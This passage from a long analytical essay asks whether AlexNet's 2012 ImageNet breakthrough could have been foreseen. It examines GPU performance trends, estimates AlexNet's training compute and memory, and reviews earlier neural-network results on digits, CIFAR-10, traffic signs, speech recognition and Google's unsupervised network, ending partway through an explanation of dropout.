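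The descriptions do not support that conclusion. The best MIT entry combined visual words, color, a scene summary called GIST, and something labeled "bestc101," perhaps features that had done well on Caltech 101, an older test with 101 categories. If the entry contained a layered model, it was probably in this last part, but MIT submitted no result for that part alone. The only part scored separately was a simple classifier on visual words, trained on 600,000 photographs, which had an error of 73.1%. Adding the other features lowered the error considerably, but the results don't show which ones helped.

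Even a poor score for HMAX by itself would have been only limited evidence that AlexNet would do poorly. Models like HMAX usually fix their first filters in advance and take later templates from sample images, whereas AlexNet adjusted all its layers to reduce its errors on the labeled photographs.

In these two contests, the clearest hint of the 2012 fall in error was in the 2010 winners' slides. Under the heading "Long way to go," Lin and colleagues listed the categories on which their program did badly and suggested more data and better features, including "hierarchical coding" and "discriminative coding." These terms describe a convolutional network quite well, because its later layers build on the features of earlier ones and training selects the features that best separate the categories. They would also have described a further refinement of NEC's codebooks, and the slides included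 no estimate of how much either idea would improve results, or when.

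## The speed of graphics processors, 2006 to 2012

No large neural network competed in either contest before 2012, so any reason to expect one had to come from outside the contests. Hardware is an obvious place to start, because manufacturers publish the speed of every card and speeds rise regularly enough to extrapolate.

The speed of graphics processors is usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), a count of additions and multiplications. The figures here are for 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven decimal digits, according to Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025). *Trends in GPU price-performance*, from the research institute Epoch AI, uses a good data set for the years before AlexNet, with 470 cards released between 2006 and 2021. The institute's newer series, *Chip performance per dollar*, begins only in 2023.

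Epoch AI found that the speed of graphics processors doubled every 2.31 years (95% interval 2.14 to 2.51) and speed per dollar every 2.46 years (2.24 to 2.72). At those rates, speed increases about sixfold in six years, and speed per dollar about 5.4-fold. Earlier estimates of the doubling time for speed per dollar ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years, but Epoch considers anything below two years or above three implausible.

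Epoch fitted one straight line to all 15 years and did not test whether the slope changed before 2012. The specifications of NVIDIA's leading consumer cards allow a rough check.

| Card | On sale from | Cores and clock speed | Peak speed (billion FLOP/s) | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8800 GTX | November 2006 | 128 at 1.350 GHz | 346 | 0.75 GB |
| GTX 280 | June 2008 | 240 at 1.296 GHz | 622 | 1 GB |
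| GTX 480 | March 2010 | 480 at 1.401 GHz | 1,345 | 1.5 GB |
| GTX 580 | November 2010 | 512 at 1.544 GHz | 1,581 | 1.5 GB, later also 3 GB |
| GTX 680 | March 2012 | 1,536 at 1.006 GHz | 3,090 | 2 GB |

Peak speed is the number of cores times the clock speed times two, since each core can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle. NVIDIA advertised higher figures for the 8800 GTX and GTX 280 by counting an extra multiplication that programs could rarely use. The doubling time was 1.9 years from the 8800 GTX to the GTX 280 and 1.8 years from the GTX 280 to the GTX 580, so the growth rate barely changed. The GTX 680 doubled the peak again in 16 months, but the Toronto team trained AlexNet on the older GTX 580.

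The longer record for professional cards does not suggest a bend either. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, studied 102 cards released from 2007 to 2025. They attribute the largest gains to innovations that came after 2012: 16-bit arithmetic and faster memory in 2016, and special units for multiplying small matrices in 2017. They also found that memory size and bandwidth doubled about every 3.3 to 3.4 years, compared with every 1.67 years for 32-bit speed.

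### Putting neural networks on GPUs

The cards abruptly became easier for researchers to use in 2007, when NVIDIA released CUDA, a general programming language similar to C. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) explains that researchers previously had to translate every calculation into graphical operations. A chart of the cards' speed or price would not have shown this change.

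In *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006) ran convolutional networks for character recognition on a GPU. They also turned convolution into the multiplication of two matrices. The program copies each small neighborhood of the image into a row of one matrix and puts the filters in the columns of the other. The product holds every filter's response at every position. Because the neighborhoods overlap, the program stores many pixels several times, but it can use existing fast routines for multiplying matrices.

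In 2009, several groups used CUDA to write neural network programs for graphics processors. More than three years before AlexNet, Krizhevsky (2009), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA*, described a program for color images of 32 by 32 pixels and wrote that he had found no other implementation of the convolution he needed. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-Scale Deep Unsupervised Learning Using Graphics Processors*, worked on networks that learn from unlabeled data. Scherer and Behnke (2009), in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, were interested in larger photographs.

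Cireşan's group, at the Swiss institute IDSIA, began with plain networks, in which each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. It moved to convolutional networks in the report *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, January 2011). A conference version followed, *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*.

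| Program | What ran faster | Reported speed-up | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chellapilla and colleagues, 2006 | convolutional networks | 3.1 to 4.1 times | apparently a plain CPU program |
| Krizhevsky, 2009 | convolutions only | 125 to 150 times | Intel Core 2 Duo, 2.4 GHz |
| Raina and colleagues, 2009 | a network with 100 million weights | from several weeks to about a day | a conventional processor |
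| Scherer and Behnke, 2009 | convolutional networks | about 100 times | an ordinary CPU |
| Cireşan and colleagues, 2010 | plain networks | 40 times | Intel Core2 Quad 9450, 2.66 GHz |
| Cireşan and colleagues, 2011 | convolutional networks | 10 to 60 times | a compiler-optimized CPU program |

These figures do not form a trend, because the baselines differ so much. Chellapilla and colleagues also made their CPU program 2.4 to 3.0 times faster by using matrix multiplication. If the GPU speed-up was measured against the same baseline, the GPU was only about 1.3 or 1.4 times as fast as this faster CPU program.

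Krizhevsky's figure is the highest, but it covers only the convolutions, which took 90% of the training time. If the other 10% had not sped up, the whole program would have run about nine times faster. In the 2011 comparison, the lower figure is for small networks, which fit into the CPU's fast cache memory and leave much of the GPU idle. The 60-fold gain is for very large networks, for which one pass through the training images took 35 minutes on the GPU and over 35 hours on the CPU.

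Krizhevsky's later program, *cuda-convnet*, required a card of NVIDIA's Fermi generation, such as the GTX 480 or 580. He and his coauthors used this code for AlexNet, but their paper contains no comparison with a CPU. If the 60-fold ratio applied to AlexNet, a single CPU would have needed almost two years for one training run.

The most direct hint in this literature is in Scherer and Behnke's 2009 abstract. They wrote that training on large sets of high-resolution images was too much for ordinary CPUs, and that their speed-up made it possible to apply convolutional networks to high-resolution photographs. This claim was about what the hardware could run, so a reader would still have had to guess how accurate such a network would be.

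Cireşan and colleagues went further in 2010 and suggested that hardware progress might matter more than algorithmic progress. They put growth in computing power per euro at 100- to 1,000-fold per decade, or a doubling every 1.0 to 1.5 years. On Epoch's trend, GPUs improve only about 17-fold per decade. A forecaster who relied on the faster rate would have expected large networks to become affordable sooner than they did.

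### How much arithmetic AlexNet required

Krizhevsky and colleagues did not report the number of operations in a training run, but their description of the layers is enough to estimate it. Each output of a layer requires one multiplication and one addition for each input used to compute it.

| Layer | Outputs | Inputs per output | Multiply-add pairs per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 | 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 | 105 million |
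| Convolutional 2 | 27 × 27 × 256 = 186,624 | 5 × 5 × 48 = 1,200 | 224 million |
| Convolutional 3 | 13 × 13 × 384 = 64,896 | 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 | 150 million |
| Convolutional 4 | 13 × 13 × 384 = 64,896 | 3 × 3 × 192 = 1,728 | 112 million |
| Convolutional 5 | 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 | 3 × 3 × 192 = 1,728 | 75 million |
| Three fully connected layers | 4,096 + 4,096 + 1,000 | 9,216, then 4,096 twice | 59 million |

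The total is about 724 million pairs, or 1.45 billion operations. The convolutional layers account for 92% of the arithmetic but only about 4% of the weights. The paper's figure of 253,440 outputs for the first layer is probably a mistake, because dividing it among 96 filters gives 2,640 positions, which cannot form a square grid. Using that figure would lower the total by only 2%.

Those 1.45 billion operations produce only the network's guess. To learn from a photograph, the program must also calculate how the error depends on each layer's weights and on each layer's inputs, and each of these calculations takes about as much work as the guess. Learning from one photograph therefore takes about 3 × 1.45 billion ≈ 4.3 billion operations.

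The team trained the network for roughly 90 passes through 1.2 million photographs, so it processed about 108 million images. At about 4.3 billion operations per image, the whole run required about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations.

Two GTX 580 cards have a combined peak of 3.16 × 10¹² operations per second. At that speed the run would take about 148,000 seconds, or 41 hours. The paper reports five to six days, so the cards ran at 29% to 34% of their peak (about a quarter if the run took a full week, as the team had earlier reported). This is plausible because the peak assumes that every core multiplies and adds in every cycle and never waits for data from memory or the other card.

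A single network had an error of 18.2% in the 2012 contest. The team reached 16.4% by averaging the predictions of five networks. Training all five on one pair of cards would have taken about four weeks.

### The same run on older cards

If older cards had reached the same share of their peak speed, the run would have taken longer in proportion to their lower peak. This probably underestimates the time they would have needed. Cireşan and colleagues found that their program ran two to three times faster on a GTX 480 than on a GTX 285, a slightly faster successor to the GTX 280, although the peak speed was only 1.9 times as high. They credited a new cache for data from main memory in Fermi cards such as the GTX 480. The last column of the table assumes that AlexNet would have gained as much from the move to Fermi and that the 8800 GTX was no less efficient than the GTX 280.

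| Two cards of this type | Days, by peak speed alone | Days, allowing for the gain Cireşan's group measured |
|---|---|---|
| 8800 GTX (2006) | 25 | 27 to 40 |
| GTX 280 (2008) | 14 | 15 to 22 |
| GTX 480 (March 2010) | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| GTX 580 (November 2010) | 5.5 (reported: 5 to 6) | 5.5 |

A run of three or four weeks is inconvenient but possible. But a team that needed 20 consecutive runs to find good settings would have spent about four months on a pair of GTX 580s, 10 to 15 months on GTX 280s, and a year and a half to more than two years on 8800 GTXs.

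Memory was a harder limit. The 60 million weights take 240 MB as 32-bit numbers, and storing each weight's current gradient and a running record of its earlier updates brings the total to 720 MB. The outputs of 650,000 neurons for a batch of 128 photographs, with an error signal for each output, add about 670 MB. Training therefore needs at least about 1.4 GB across both cards, not counting the photographs, intermediate results or working space.

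The actual program needed far more memory than the minimum. Krizhevsky and colleagues explained that they used two cards because the network was too big for the 3 GB on one. Two 8800 GTXs, with 1.5 GB together, or two GTX 280s, with 2 GB, could not have held AlexNet as the team trained it. Two standard GTX 480s, with 3 GB together, would have fallen just short.

Researchers could have worked around the limited memory. Smaller batches require storing fewer outputs, though they use the GPU less efficiently. A team could also have divided the network among more cards, and the IDSIA group had four in one computer by January 2011. NVIDIA's professional C1060 card of 2008 had 4 GB of memory and the same chip as the GTX 280. Two C1060s could probably have trained AlexNet in two or three weeks, at a much higher price.

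An observer in 2010 who estimated AlexNet's training time from published results would have got a more discouraging answer. Cireşan and colleagues reported up to five billion weight updates per second on a GTX 280. In their plain networks, each update corresponds to one multiply-add pair in the forward pass, and the forward passes in AlexNet's training required 7.8 × 10¹⁶ such pairs. At that rate, training would have taken about 180 days on one card and three months on two.

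The estimate is too high because their program learned from one image at a time and used each weight only once after fetching it from memory. A convolutional layer applies the same filter across the whole photograph, and AlexNet's program processed 128 photographs together, so the cores spent less time waiting for data. Few outsiders would have known how much to correct for this.

### When AlexNet became feasible

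The GTX 580 went on sale in November 2010, and the IDSIA group was already using it in January 2011. Board makers released the 3 GB version a little later. AlexNet's program also needed its two cards to read each other's memory directly. Krizhevsky lists his code as written for CUDA 4.0, which NVIDIA released in 2011. The training photographs had been available since the 2010 contest. All the hardware, software and data therefore existed in 2011, more than a year before the 2012 deadline.

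A smaller network would have been possible slightly sooner. Krizhevsky and colleagues compared AlexNet with a version that had about half as many filters and fitted on one card. The smaller version's top-5 error was 1.2 percentage points higher. Adding that to the 18.2% of a single AlexNet gives about 19.4%, still well below the runner-up's 26.2%, so the second card made little difference to who won.

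Software could speed up training as much as several generations of cards. AlexNet's neurons output zero for a negative sum and the sum itself otherwise, whereas older networks squeezed the sum into a fixed range with a smooth curve. In a test on small color images, a four-layer network reached a training error of 25% six times faster with the new neurons than with the older ones. On Epoch's trend, hardware takes six years to become six times faster. The gain varied between networks, but if the older neurons had slowed AlexNet by the same factor, training it on 2010 cards would have taken about 33 days, no faster than with the new neurons on 2006 cards. Dropout, another of the team's techniques, slowed training by roughly doubling the number of steps.

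Hardware therefore gives only the earliest date at which the network could have been trained, and even that date depends on the program and on how long the researchers were willing to wait. Someone who knew the size of the network in advance could have calculated that a university group could afford to train it from about 2011. They could not have predicted from hardware alone whether anyone would try in 2012 or 2014, or what the error would be.

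The use of GPUs did not clearly point to neural networks either, since the Amsterdam team had used a GPU in 2011 with hand-designed features. An observer who knew only that ImageNet teams had started buying GPUs might reasonably have expected better versions of the existing programs.

Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that all their experiments suggested their results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available." They said the network's size was limited mainly by GPU memory and by the training time they were willing to tolerate. Their paper appeared after the contest, so this prediction could not have signaled the 2012 result. Using two cards instead of one lowered their error by 1.2 points, and in Epoch's trend the speed of a card doubles every 2.31 years. If each doubling were worth that much, faster GPUs would have lowered the error by about half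 a point a year. Among entries that used only the supplied images, the best error fell by 9.4 points between the 2011 and 2012 contests.

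## Neural-network results before ImageNet, 2006 to mid-2012

No one could tell from hardware how accurate a large network would be, so the evidence had to come from results on other tasks. Between 2006 and early 2012, neural networks set records on handwritten digits, traffic signs, small color photographs and recorded speech, and Google tested a very large one on photographs from ImageNet. But some researchers found in those years that much simpler programs matched deep networks on small photographs, so the evidence was less clear at the time than it looks today.

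### Pre-training without labels

Networks with many layers had a reputation for being hard to train. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error. For a weight in the first layer, this effect is a product with one factor for every later layer. Each factor includes the slope of the neurons' function, which is never more than 1/4 for the S-shaped function used in many networks. If the weights are close to 1, six layers multiply the effect by at most (1/4)⁶, or 1/4,096. The last layers then learn while the first ones stay near their random starting values.

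In 2006, Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh introduced unsupervised pre-training as a way around this problem. In a typical version, the program first trains one layer on images without labels, for instance by requiring that the image can be reconstructed from the layer's outputs. It then trains a second layer on the first layer's outputs, and so on. It uses labels only at the end, when it adjusts all the weights together by gradient descent, starting from features that already describe images fairly well.

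Many researchers took up the idea. Coates, Lee and Ng wrote in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2011) that most of the work since then had gone into new algorithms for training single layers, which researchers then stacked.

AlexNet started from random weights, and the version with the 16.4% error was trained only on labeled photographs. Someone who followed pre-training, the busiest line of neural-network research, would therefore have been watching a technique that AlexNet did not need. Pre-training was most attractive where labels were scarce, and ILSVRC had plenty of them.

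### Handwritten digits

The standard test for small networks was MNIST, a set of 70,000 grayscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels wide, with 10,000 of them for testing. A convolutional network had reached an error of 0.40% in 2003, and a pre-trained one reached 0.39% in 2006. In 2010, Cireşan and colleagues asked whether deep networks needed pre-training or just more training time.

Their best plain network had 12.1 million weights, about 200 for each training image, compared with 47 per image in the later AlexNet. To keep the network from memorizing the images, the program slightly rotated, stretched and bent each one before every pass, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. After almost five days of training on one graphics card, its error was 0.35%. This was public evidence that a network could have far more weights than training images and still do well on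 new ones.

*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, March 2011) reported an error rate of 0.31% from averaging the outputs of several plain networks. The group's convolutional networks then lowered the error to 0.27% and, in February 2012, to 0.23%, close to the roughly 0.2% that earlier researchers had estimated for people.

On the 10,000 test images, the record fell from 40 mistakes in 2003 to 23 in 2012. A single step, such as 35 to 31, could be due to chance. Even the whole decline was weak evidence about ImageNet, because the digits have no color, background or change of viewpoint, and older methods already recognized over 99% of them.

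### A single layer that beat deeper networks

CIFAR-10 was a better guide to ImageNet because its images are photographs. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten categories, such as cats, frogs and airplanes, but each image is only 32 by 32 pixels. Coates, Lee and Ng used it to measure how much depth and clever training algorithms contributed, and got their best result with a very simple program.

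The program cuts random 6-by-6-pixel patches from the training images, evens out their brightness and contrast, and removes correlations between neighboring pixels. It then applies K-means clustering, which finds K typical patches by repeatedly assigning every patch to the nearest typical one and replacing each typical patch with the average of those assigned to it. This needs no labels and hardly any tuning.

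To describe a new image, the program compares the patch at every position with all K typical patches. If z_k is the distance to typical patch k and μ is the mean of the K distances, feature k is

f_k = max(0, μ − z_k).

If three typical patches are at distances of 2, 4 and 9, the mean distance is 5 and the features are 3, 1 and 0. The program adds up the features within each quarter of the image and passes the 4K totals to a linear classifier. Apart from the learned patches, the method is close to the visual-word pipelines that teams used on PASCAL.

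With 4,000 typical patches, the error on CIFAR-10 was 20.4%. The best earlier result was 21.1%, from a two-layer pre-trained convolutional network by Krizhevsky, and a three-layer pre-trained model had an error of 29.0%. Details of the set-up mattered more than the learning algorithm. For example, taking patches two pixels apart instead of one raised the error by at least 3 percentage points.

In December 2010, before the result was formally published, a machine-learning blogger called it "The Deep Learning Killer" in *NIPS 2010* (2010). Honglak Lee, one of the paper's authors, reportedly agreed that it was a blow to the field and said that deep learning should move to larger images and harder data sets. The blogger was unsure how deep networks would perform on larger images and expected stiffer competition there, since the small data sets had been made with deep learning in mind.

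Lee's advice describes what the Toronto team did in 2012, but an observer in 2011 could just as reasonably have concluded that depth was not worth the effort. The evidence for that conclusion was narrower than the blog post's title suggests. The deep networks in the CIFAR-10 comparison were pre-trained, so the result counted more against pre-training than against depth. The comparison also showed that more features consistently gave better results, which favored anyone who could train a larger model. By late 2011, Coates and Ng had themselves reduced the error to 18.0% with a system of several layers, described in *Selecting Receptive Fields in Deep Networks*.

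### Traffic signs, Chinese characters and CIFAR-10

In February 2012, seven months before the ImageNet deadline, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber published results on a range of tests in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012). They trained convolutional networks of six to ten layers on graphics cards, starting from random weights and using only labeled images. They put max-pooling layers between the convolutional layers. Max-pooling keeps only the strongest response in each small block, so the exact position of a detail matters less. They then averaged the outputs of several networks.

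| Test | Categories | Training images | Width used, in pixels | Best error by others | Cireşan's group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10 | 60,000 | 29 | 0.39% | 0.23% |
| Chinese characters, scanned | 3,755 | 938,679 | 48 | 10.01% | 6.5% |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 26,640 | 48 | 1.69% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 32 | 18.50% | 11.21% |
| NORB toys, cluttered scenes | 6 | 291,600 | 48 | 5.00% | 2.70% |

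For NORB, the earlier researchers had used only a fifth of the training images. With the same fifth, the group's error was 3.57%.

The traffic signs came from a contest at a 2011 neural-network conference. The group's 25 networks misread 68 of 12,569 signs, or 0.54%. Cireşan and colleagues reported that people made twice as many errors, which implies a human error rate of about 1.1%, and that no other program had outperformed people.

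That comparison is weaker evidence about ImageNet than it sounds. Authorities design traffic signs to be easy to tell apart, and every sign of a type has the same design. The program also worked only inside a box that marked the sign, so it did not have to find the sign itself. People lost to it partly because some images were as small as 15 pixels across and varied greatly in lighting and contrast.

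The Chinese characters are more informative about scale. With 3,755 categories and almost a million training images, the test resembled ILSVRC in size and had more categories. One pass through the data took 3.4 hours on a graphics card, and the group estimated that training without one would have taken more than a year. The result was evidence that convolutional networks could handle a thousand categories, although the images were only gray characters centered on an empty background.

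CIFAR-10 is the closest of these tests to ImageNet in content, and its scores had been moving slowly.

| Date | Method | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | pre-trained convolutional network, two layers (Krizhevsky) | 21.1% |
| December 2010 | single layer of K-means features (Coates, Lee and Ng) | 20.4% |
| 2011 | convolutional network (Cireşan's group) | 19.5% |
| 2011 | single layer with a better encoding (Coates and Ng) | 18.5% |
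| Late 2011 | several layers of learned features (Coates and Ng) | 18.0% |
| February 2012 | eight convolutional networks, averaged (Cireşan's group) | 11.2% |

The best error on the small photographs fell by about 3 points between 2010 and the end of 2011, and then by almost 7 points in a single step, a relative drop of 38%. AlexNet's error was 36% below the best ImageNet score of 2011, so a drop of about the same relative size had already happened on the small photographs.

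Much of this jump came from averaging. Single networks trained on the original images had a mean error of 15.9%, only about 2 points better than the multilayer system of Coates and Ng. Averaging helps when networks make different mistakes, and some of these networks were trained on images with altered contrast. Randomly shifting the training images by up to 5% helped even more, lowering a network's error from 28% to 20%. Without the shifts, a single network would have had a clearly higher error than K-means. AlexNet also used shifted training images and averaged several networks, but an observer in early 2012 could not have known how much either would help on large photographs.

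### Did the Swiss results begin the revolution?

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who helped supervise the Swiss group's work, has since argued that its results, more than AlexNet, began the deep learning revolution in computer vision. The dates support this as a claim about priority. Between May 2011 and September 2012, the group's convolutional networks won four image-recognition contests. By February 2012, it had published nearly all of the main methods AlexNet would use: deep convolutional networks, training on graphics cards, altered copies of the training images, averaging the predictions of several networks, and no pre-training. The Toronto team cited this work and compared the layout of its own two-card network to the Swiss group's design.

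The group can't easily claim priority, though, because most of these parts were older. Cireşan and colleagues traced their networks to Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron of 1980 and to Yann LeCun's work of the 1990s, and the 2003 digit record already combined a convolutional network with distorted training images. Chellapilla's team ran such networks on a graphics processor in 2006. AlexNet also had dropout and faster-training neurons, which the Swiss networks lacked.

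If "began" means "caused," the case is weaker. The group did not enter ILSVRC, and its networks used images no more than 48 pixels wide. If its results had persuaded researchers who worked on large photographs, some sign should have appeared in the 2012 contest, a year after the traffic-sign win, but the strongest teams apart from Toronto still used Fisher vectors.

The dispute over credit also matters little to whether there was a warning. The Swiss results were public, and they were equally good evidence that a neural network might win on ImageNet whether or not they influenced the Toronto team.

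### Deep networks in speech recognition

A similar change had already begun in speech recognition. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) explained that most speech recognizers combined two statistical models. The first, a hidden Markov model, represents each sound as a chain of states. Each state can last for a shorter or longer time, so the same chain fits fast and slow speech.

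The second is a Gaussian mixture, like the one XRCE fitted to image patches. It measures how well a state fits a short slice of the recording, which the program has reduced to a list of numbers. A sound also varies with the sounds around it, so large systems had thousands of states for sounds in different contexts and grouped similar states.

Deep networks replaced the Gaussian mixtures and left the hidden Markov model in place. The network takes several neighboring slices and outputs P(s|x), the probability of each state s given the sound x. The hidden Markov model needs the reverse, p(x|s). By Bayes' rule,

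p(x|s) = P(s|x) p(x) / P(s),

and since p(x) is the same for all states, the program can simply divide the network's output by P(s), the state's frequency in the training data. Suppose the network gives state A a probability of 0.30 and state B 0.10, but A accounts for 3% of the training slices and B for only 0.5%. The scores are 10 and 20, so B fits the sound better.

Dahl, Yu and colleagues (2011) tested such a system on spoken searches from Bing's mobile service in *Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition With Context-Dependent DBN-HMMS*. George Dahl came from Hinton's group in Toronto, and his coauthors worked at Microsoft. The system got the whole sentence right 5.8 percentage points more often than the best Gaussian mixtures did. The journal version, *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for Large-Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Dahl, Yu and colleagues, 2012), reported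 this as a 16% relative fall in sentence error, which implies a drop from about 36% to about 30%.

Later in 2011, Seide, Li and Yu reported a larger result in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*. They applied the method to Switchboard, a standard test of transcribing telephone conversations. Word error, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words actually spoken, fell from 27.4% to 18.5%, or by about a third. On four other tasks that matched the training data less closely, it fell by 22% to 28%.

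Scale seems to have been important. Dahl's system learned from tens of hours of speech and distinguished hundreds of states, while Seide and colleagues used over 300 hours, more than 9,000 states and up to nine hidden layers. The tasks also differed, so scale alone may not explain Seide's larger gain, but the result gave no sign that neural networks lose their advantage with more data.

Speech specialists considered this a major break. In the talk *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, Seide (2013) said Switchboard error had by then fallen by over 40% and called this "arguably the largest gain obtained through a single technology" in the field. Observers could have noticed the change before the 2012 ImageNet contest, because Jaitly, Nguyen and colleagues (2012) had already described a resurgence of neural networks in speech recognition in *Application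 of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks to Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*.

The speech results had two weaknesses as a precedent for ImageNet. The networks were given hand-designed features, so their success did not show that a network could learn better features from raw pixels. Speech researchers had also combined neural networks with hidden Markov models since the 1990s, so they could insert a larger network into a familiar system, while computer vision researchers had no comparable system.

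The early speech networks also used pre-training, and researchers at first credited it for much of their success. *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014) pointed out that networks with random starting weights matched the best systems on several tests, and that the new systems closely resembled much older ones that had less computing power. An observer in 2011 who accepted the early explanation would have expected the next breakthrough to depend on unlabeled data.

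### Google's unsupervised network

The most prominent attempt to use unlabeled images came from Google and Stanford. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, December 2011) described a network with nine layers and a billion weights, almost 17 times as many as AlexNet. Training took three days on 16,000 processor cores and used 10 million frames from YouTube videos, each 200 by 200 pixels.

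The network repeats a block of three layers three times. The first layer in each block applies filters, the second combines neighboring responses, and the third evens out contrast. Unlike in a convolutional network, each position has its own filters. For each image x, the training of a block minimizes

‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx)²).

Neither term of the objective uses labels. The filters W₁ turn the image into features and W₂ turns the features back into an image, so the first term is small if the features preserve the image's content. The second term, weighted by λ, favors descriptions in which few groups of features are active. Hⱼ is the sum of the squares of neighboring features, and ε is a small constant.

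After training, one neuron responded mainly to faces. Used alone as a face detector, it classified 81.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". Other neurons responded to cats and human bodies. Le and colleagues then added a classifier for every ImageNet category and adjusted the whole network with labeled photographs.

| Version of ImageNet | Best earlier accuracy | Google's network, labels only | Google's network, with pre-training |
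|---|---|---|---|
| about 10,000 categories, 9 million photographs | 16.7% | 16.1% | 19.2% |
| about 22,000 categories, 14 million photographs | 9.3% | 13.6% | 15.8% |

The network's accuracy of 15.8% is not directly comparable with XRCE's 74.2% in the 2011 contest. Google's network had to choose among about 22 times as many categories, many of which differ only slightly, and its score counted a single guess instead of five. Its creators also split the photographs into training and test halves themselves, so the test photographs were not those of any contest. Sánchez and Perronnin's Fisher vectors had a top-5 accuracy of 74.3% on the 2010 contest, but only the 16.7% shown in the table.

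Only results in the same row can be compared fairly. On 22,000 categories, the pre-trained network beat the earlier record by 6.5 points, and the network without pre-training beat it by 4.3. So, despite the paper's title, labels and size explain about two-thirds of the gain. On 10,000 categories, the network without pre-training did slightly worse than Fisher vectors, the method that led on ILSVRC.

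This was mixed evidence for someone trying to foresee AlexNet. It showed that a neural network could compete on large photographs and thousands of categories, but it also suggested that beating Fisher vectors there would take pre-training and over a million core-hours, which few universities could afford. Le and colleagues did offer a useful diagnosis, suspecting that long training times had led researchers to shrink their images and networks, which kept the networks from learning complex features.

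### Whether success should have carried over

By early 2012, researchers had separately overcome most of the differences between ImageNet and the small-image tests. Convolutional networks had handled almost a million images of Chinese characters in thousands of categories, as well as the natural photographs in CIFAR-10. Google's network had used large photographs. Nobody had yet published results for a large convolutional network trained on a million labeled photographs at close to full size.

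There were good reasons to doubt that the combination would work. AlexNet's input of 224 by 224 pixels in three colors contains 150,528 numbers, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. An object in a large photograph can also appear at many more sizes and positions. Hand-designed features were harder to beat on ImageNet than on small images, as the blogger of 2010 had warned. SIFT, for example, describes patches of detail that a 32-pixel image hardly contains. These features had also been refined for years, and their error on ImageNet was still falling.

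On the other hand, networks learn their filters from the images they are trained on, and Cireşan's group had used much the same design for digits, signs, toys and animals. A convolutional layer also does not need more weights for a larger photograph. ImageNet provided a large number of labels, which the supervised approach needed most.

The table gives a rough forecast by applying each earlier proportional fall in error to 25.8%, the winning ImageNet error of 2011.

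| Earlier result | Fall in error | The same fall from 25.8% gives |
|---|---|---|
| Google's network, 10,000 categories | 3% | 25.0% |
| Google's network, 22,000 categories | 7% | 24.0% |
| Bing voice search | 16% | 21.7% |
| Switchboard | 32% | 17.4% |
| Chinese characters, scanned | 35% | 16.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 38% | 16.1% |
| German traffic signs | 68% | 8.2% |

Three of these forecasts are within about a point of AlexNet's 16.4%, but they can be identified only in hindsight. The results on ImageNet's own categories gave the highest forecast error rates, slightly above the 23.4% from extending the contest's own trend. Proportional falls understate progress on tests where most answers are still wrong, so the Google rows are probably too pessimistic. The table also includes only cases in which a network won, and researchers are less likely to publish the others.

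Given the success on small images, an observer should have expected a large convolutional network to be competitive on ImageNet, with a real chance of a big win. But that success could not show when a team would enter one. Suppose the observer gave a one-in-three chance that a team would do so in 2012, and a one-in-three chance that the network would then repeat the CIFAR-10 improvement. The probability of a large fall in error that year would be one in nine, or 11%, which is well above what the contest scores alone suggested but too low to predict a fall. In July 2012 the Toronto group published an error rate for such a network on ImageNet's own photographs, which would have removed most of the doubt.

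## The preprint of July 2012 that already held the ImageNet record

On 3 July 2012, almost three months before the contest deadline, Hinton and his two AlexNet teammates, with Nitish Srivastava and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, posted *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, a preprint about a training method called dropout. In one paragraph, they reported that a convolutional network had set a record on the photographs from the 2010 ImageNet contest. Readers no longer had to guess whether success on digits or traffic signs would carry over to ImageNet.

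### How dropout works

Hinton and colleagues blamed a large network's tendency to memorize its training images on co-adaptation, in which a neuron learns a feature that helps only in combination with particular other neurons. For example, one neuron might respond to both dogs' ears and certain curtains, while three others cancel its mistakes on the curtains in the training photographs. The cancellation would fail on a new photograph with different curtains.

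Dropout makes it risky for a neuron to rely on others. In training, the program repeats these steps:

1. For each training image, it switches off every neuron in a layer with a probability of 0.5, independently of the rest.
2. It calculates the network's guess using only the neurons that are left.
3. It adjusts the weights of those neurons by gradient descent, as usual.
4. It switches all the neurons back on and makes a new random choice for the next image.

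A neuron therefore has to learn something that is useful with almost any combination of other neurons active. At test time the program uses all the neurons but halves their outgoing weights, because about twice as many are active as in training. Suppose two neurons with outputs of 4 and 2 feed a later neuron through weights of 1 and 3. The later neuron receives 10 if both are on, 4 or 6 if only one is, and 0 if neither is. The average is 5, and the halved weights give the same result, 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1.5 = 5.

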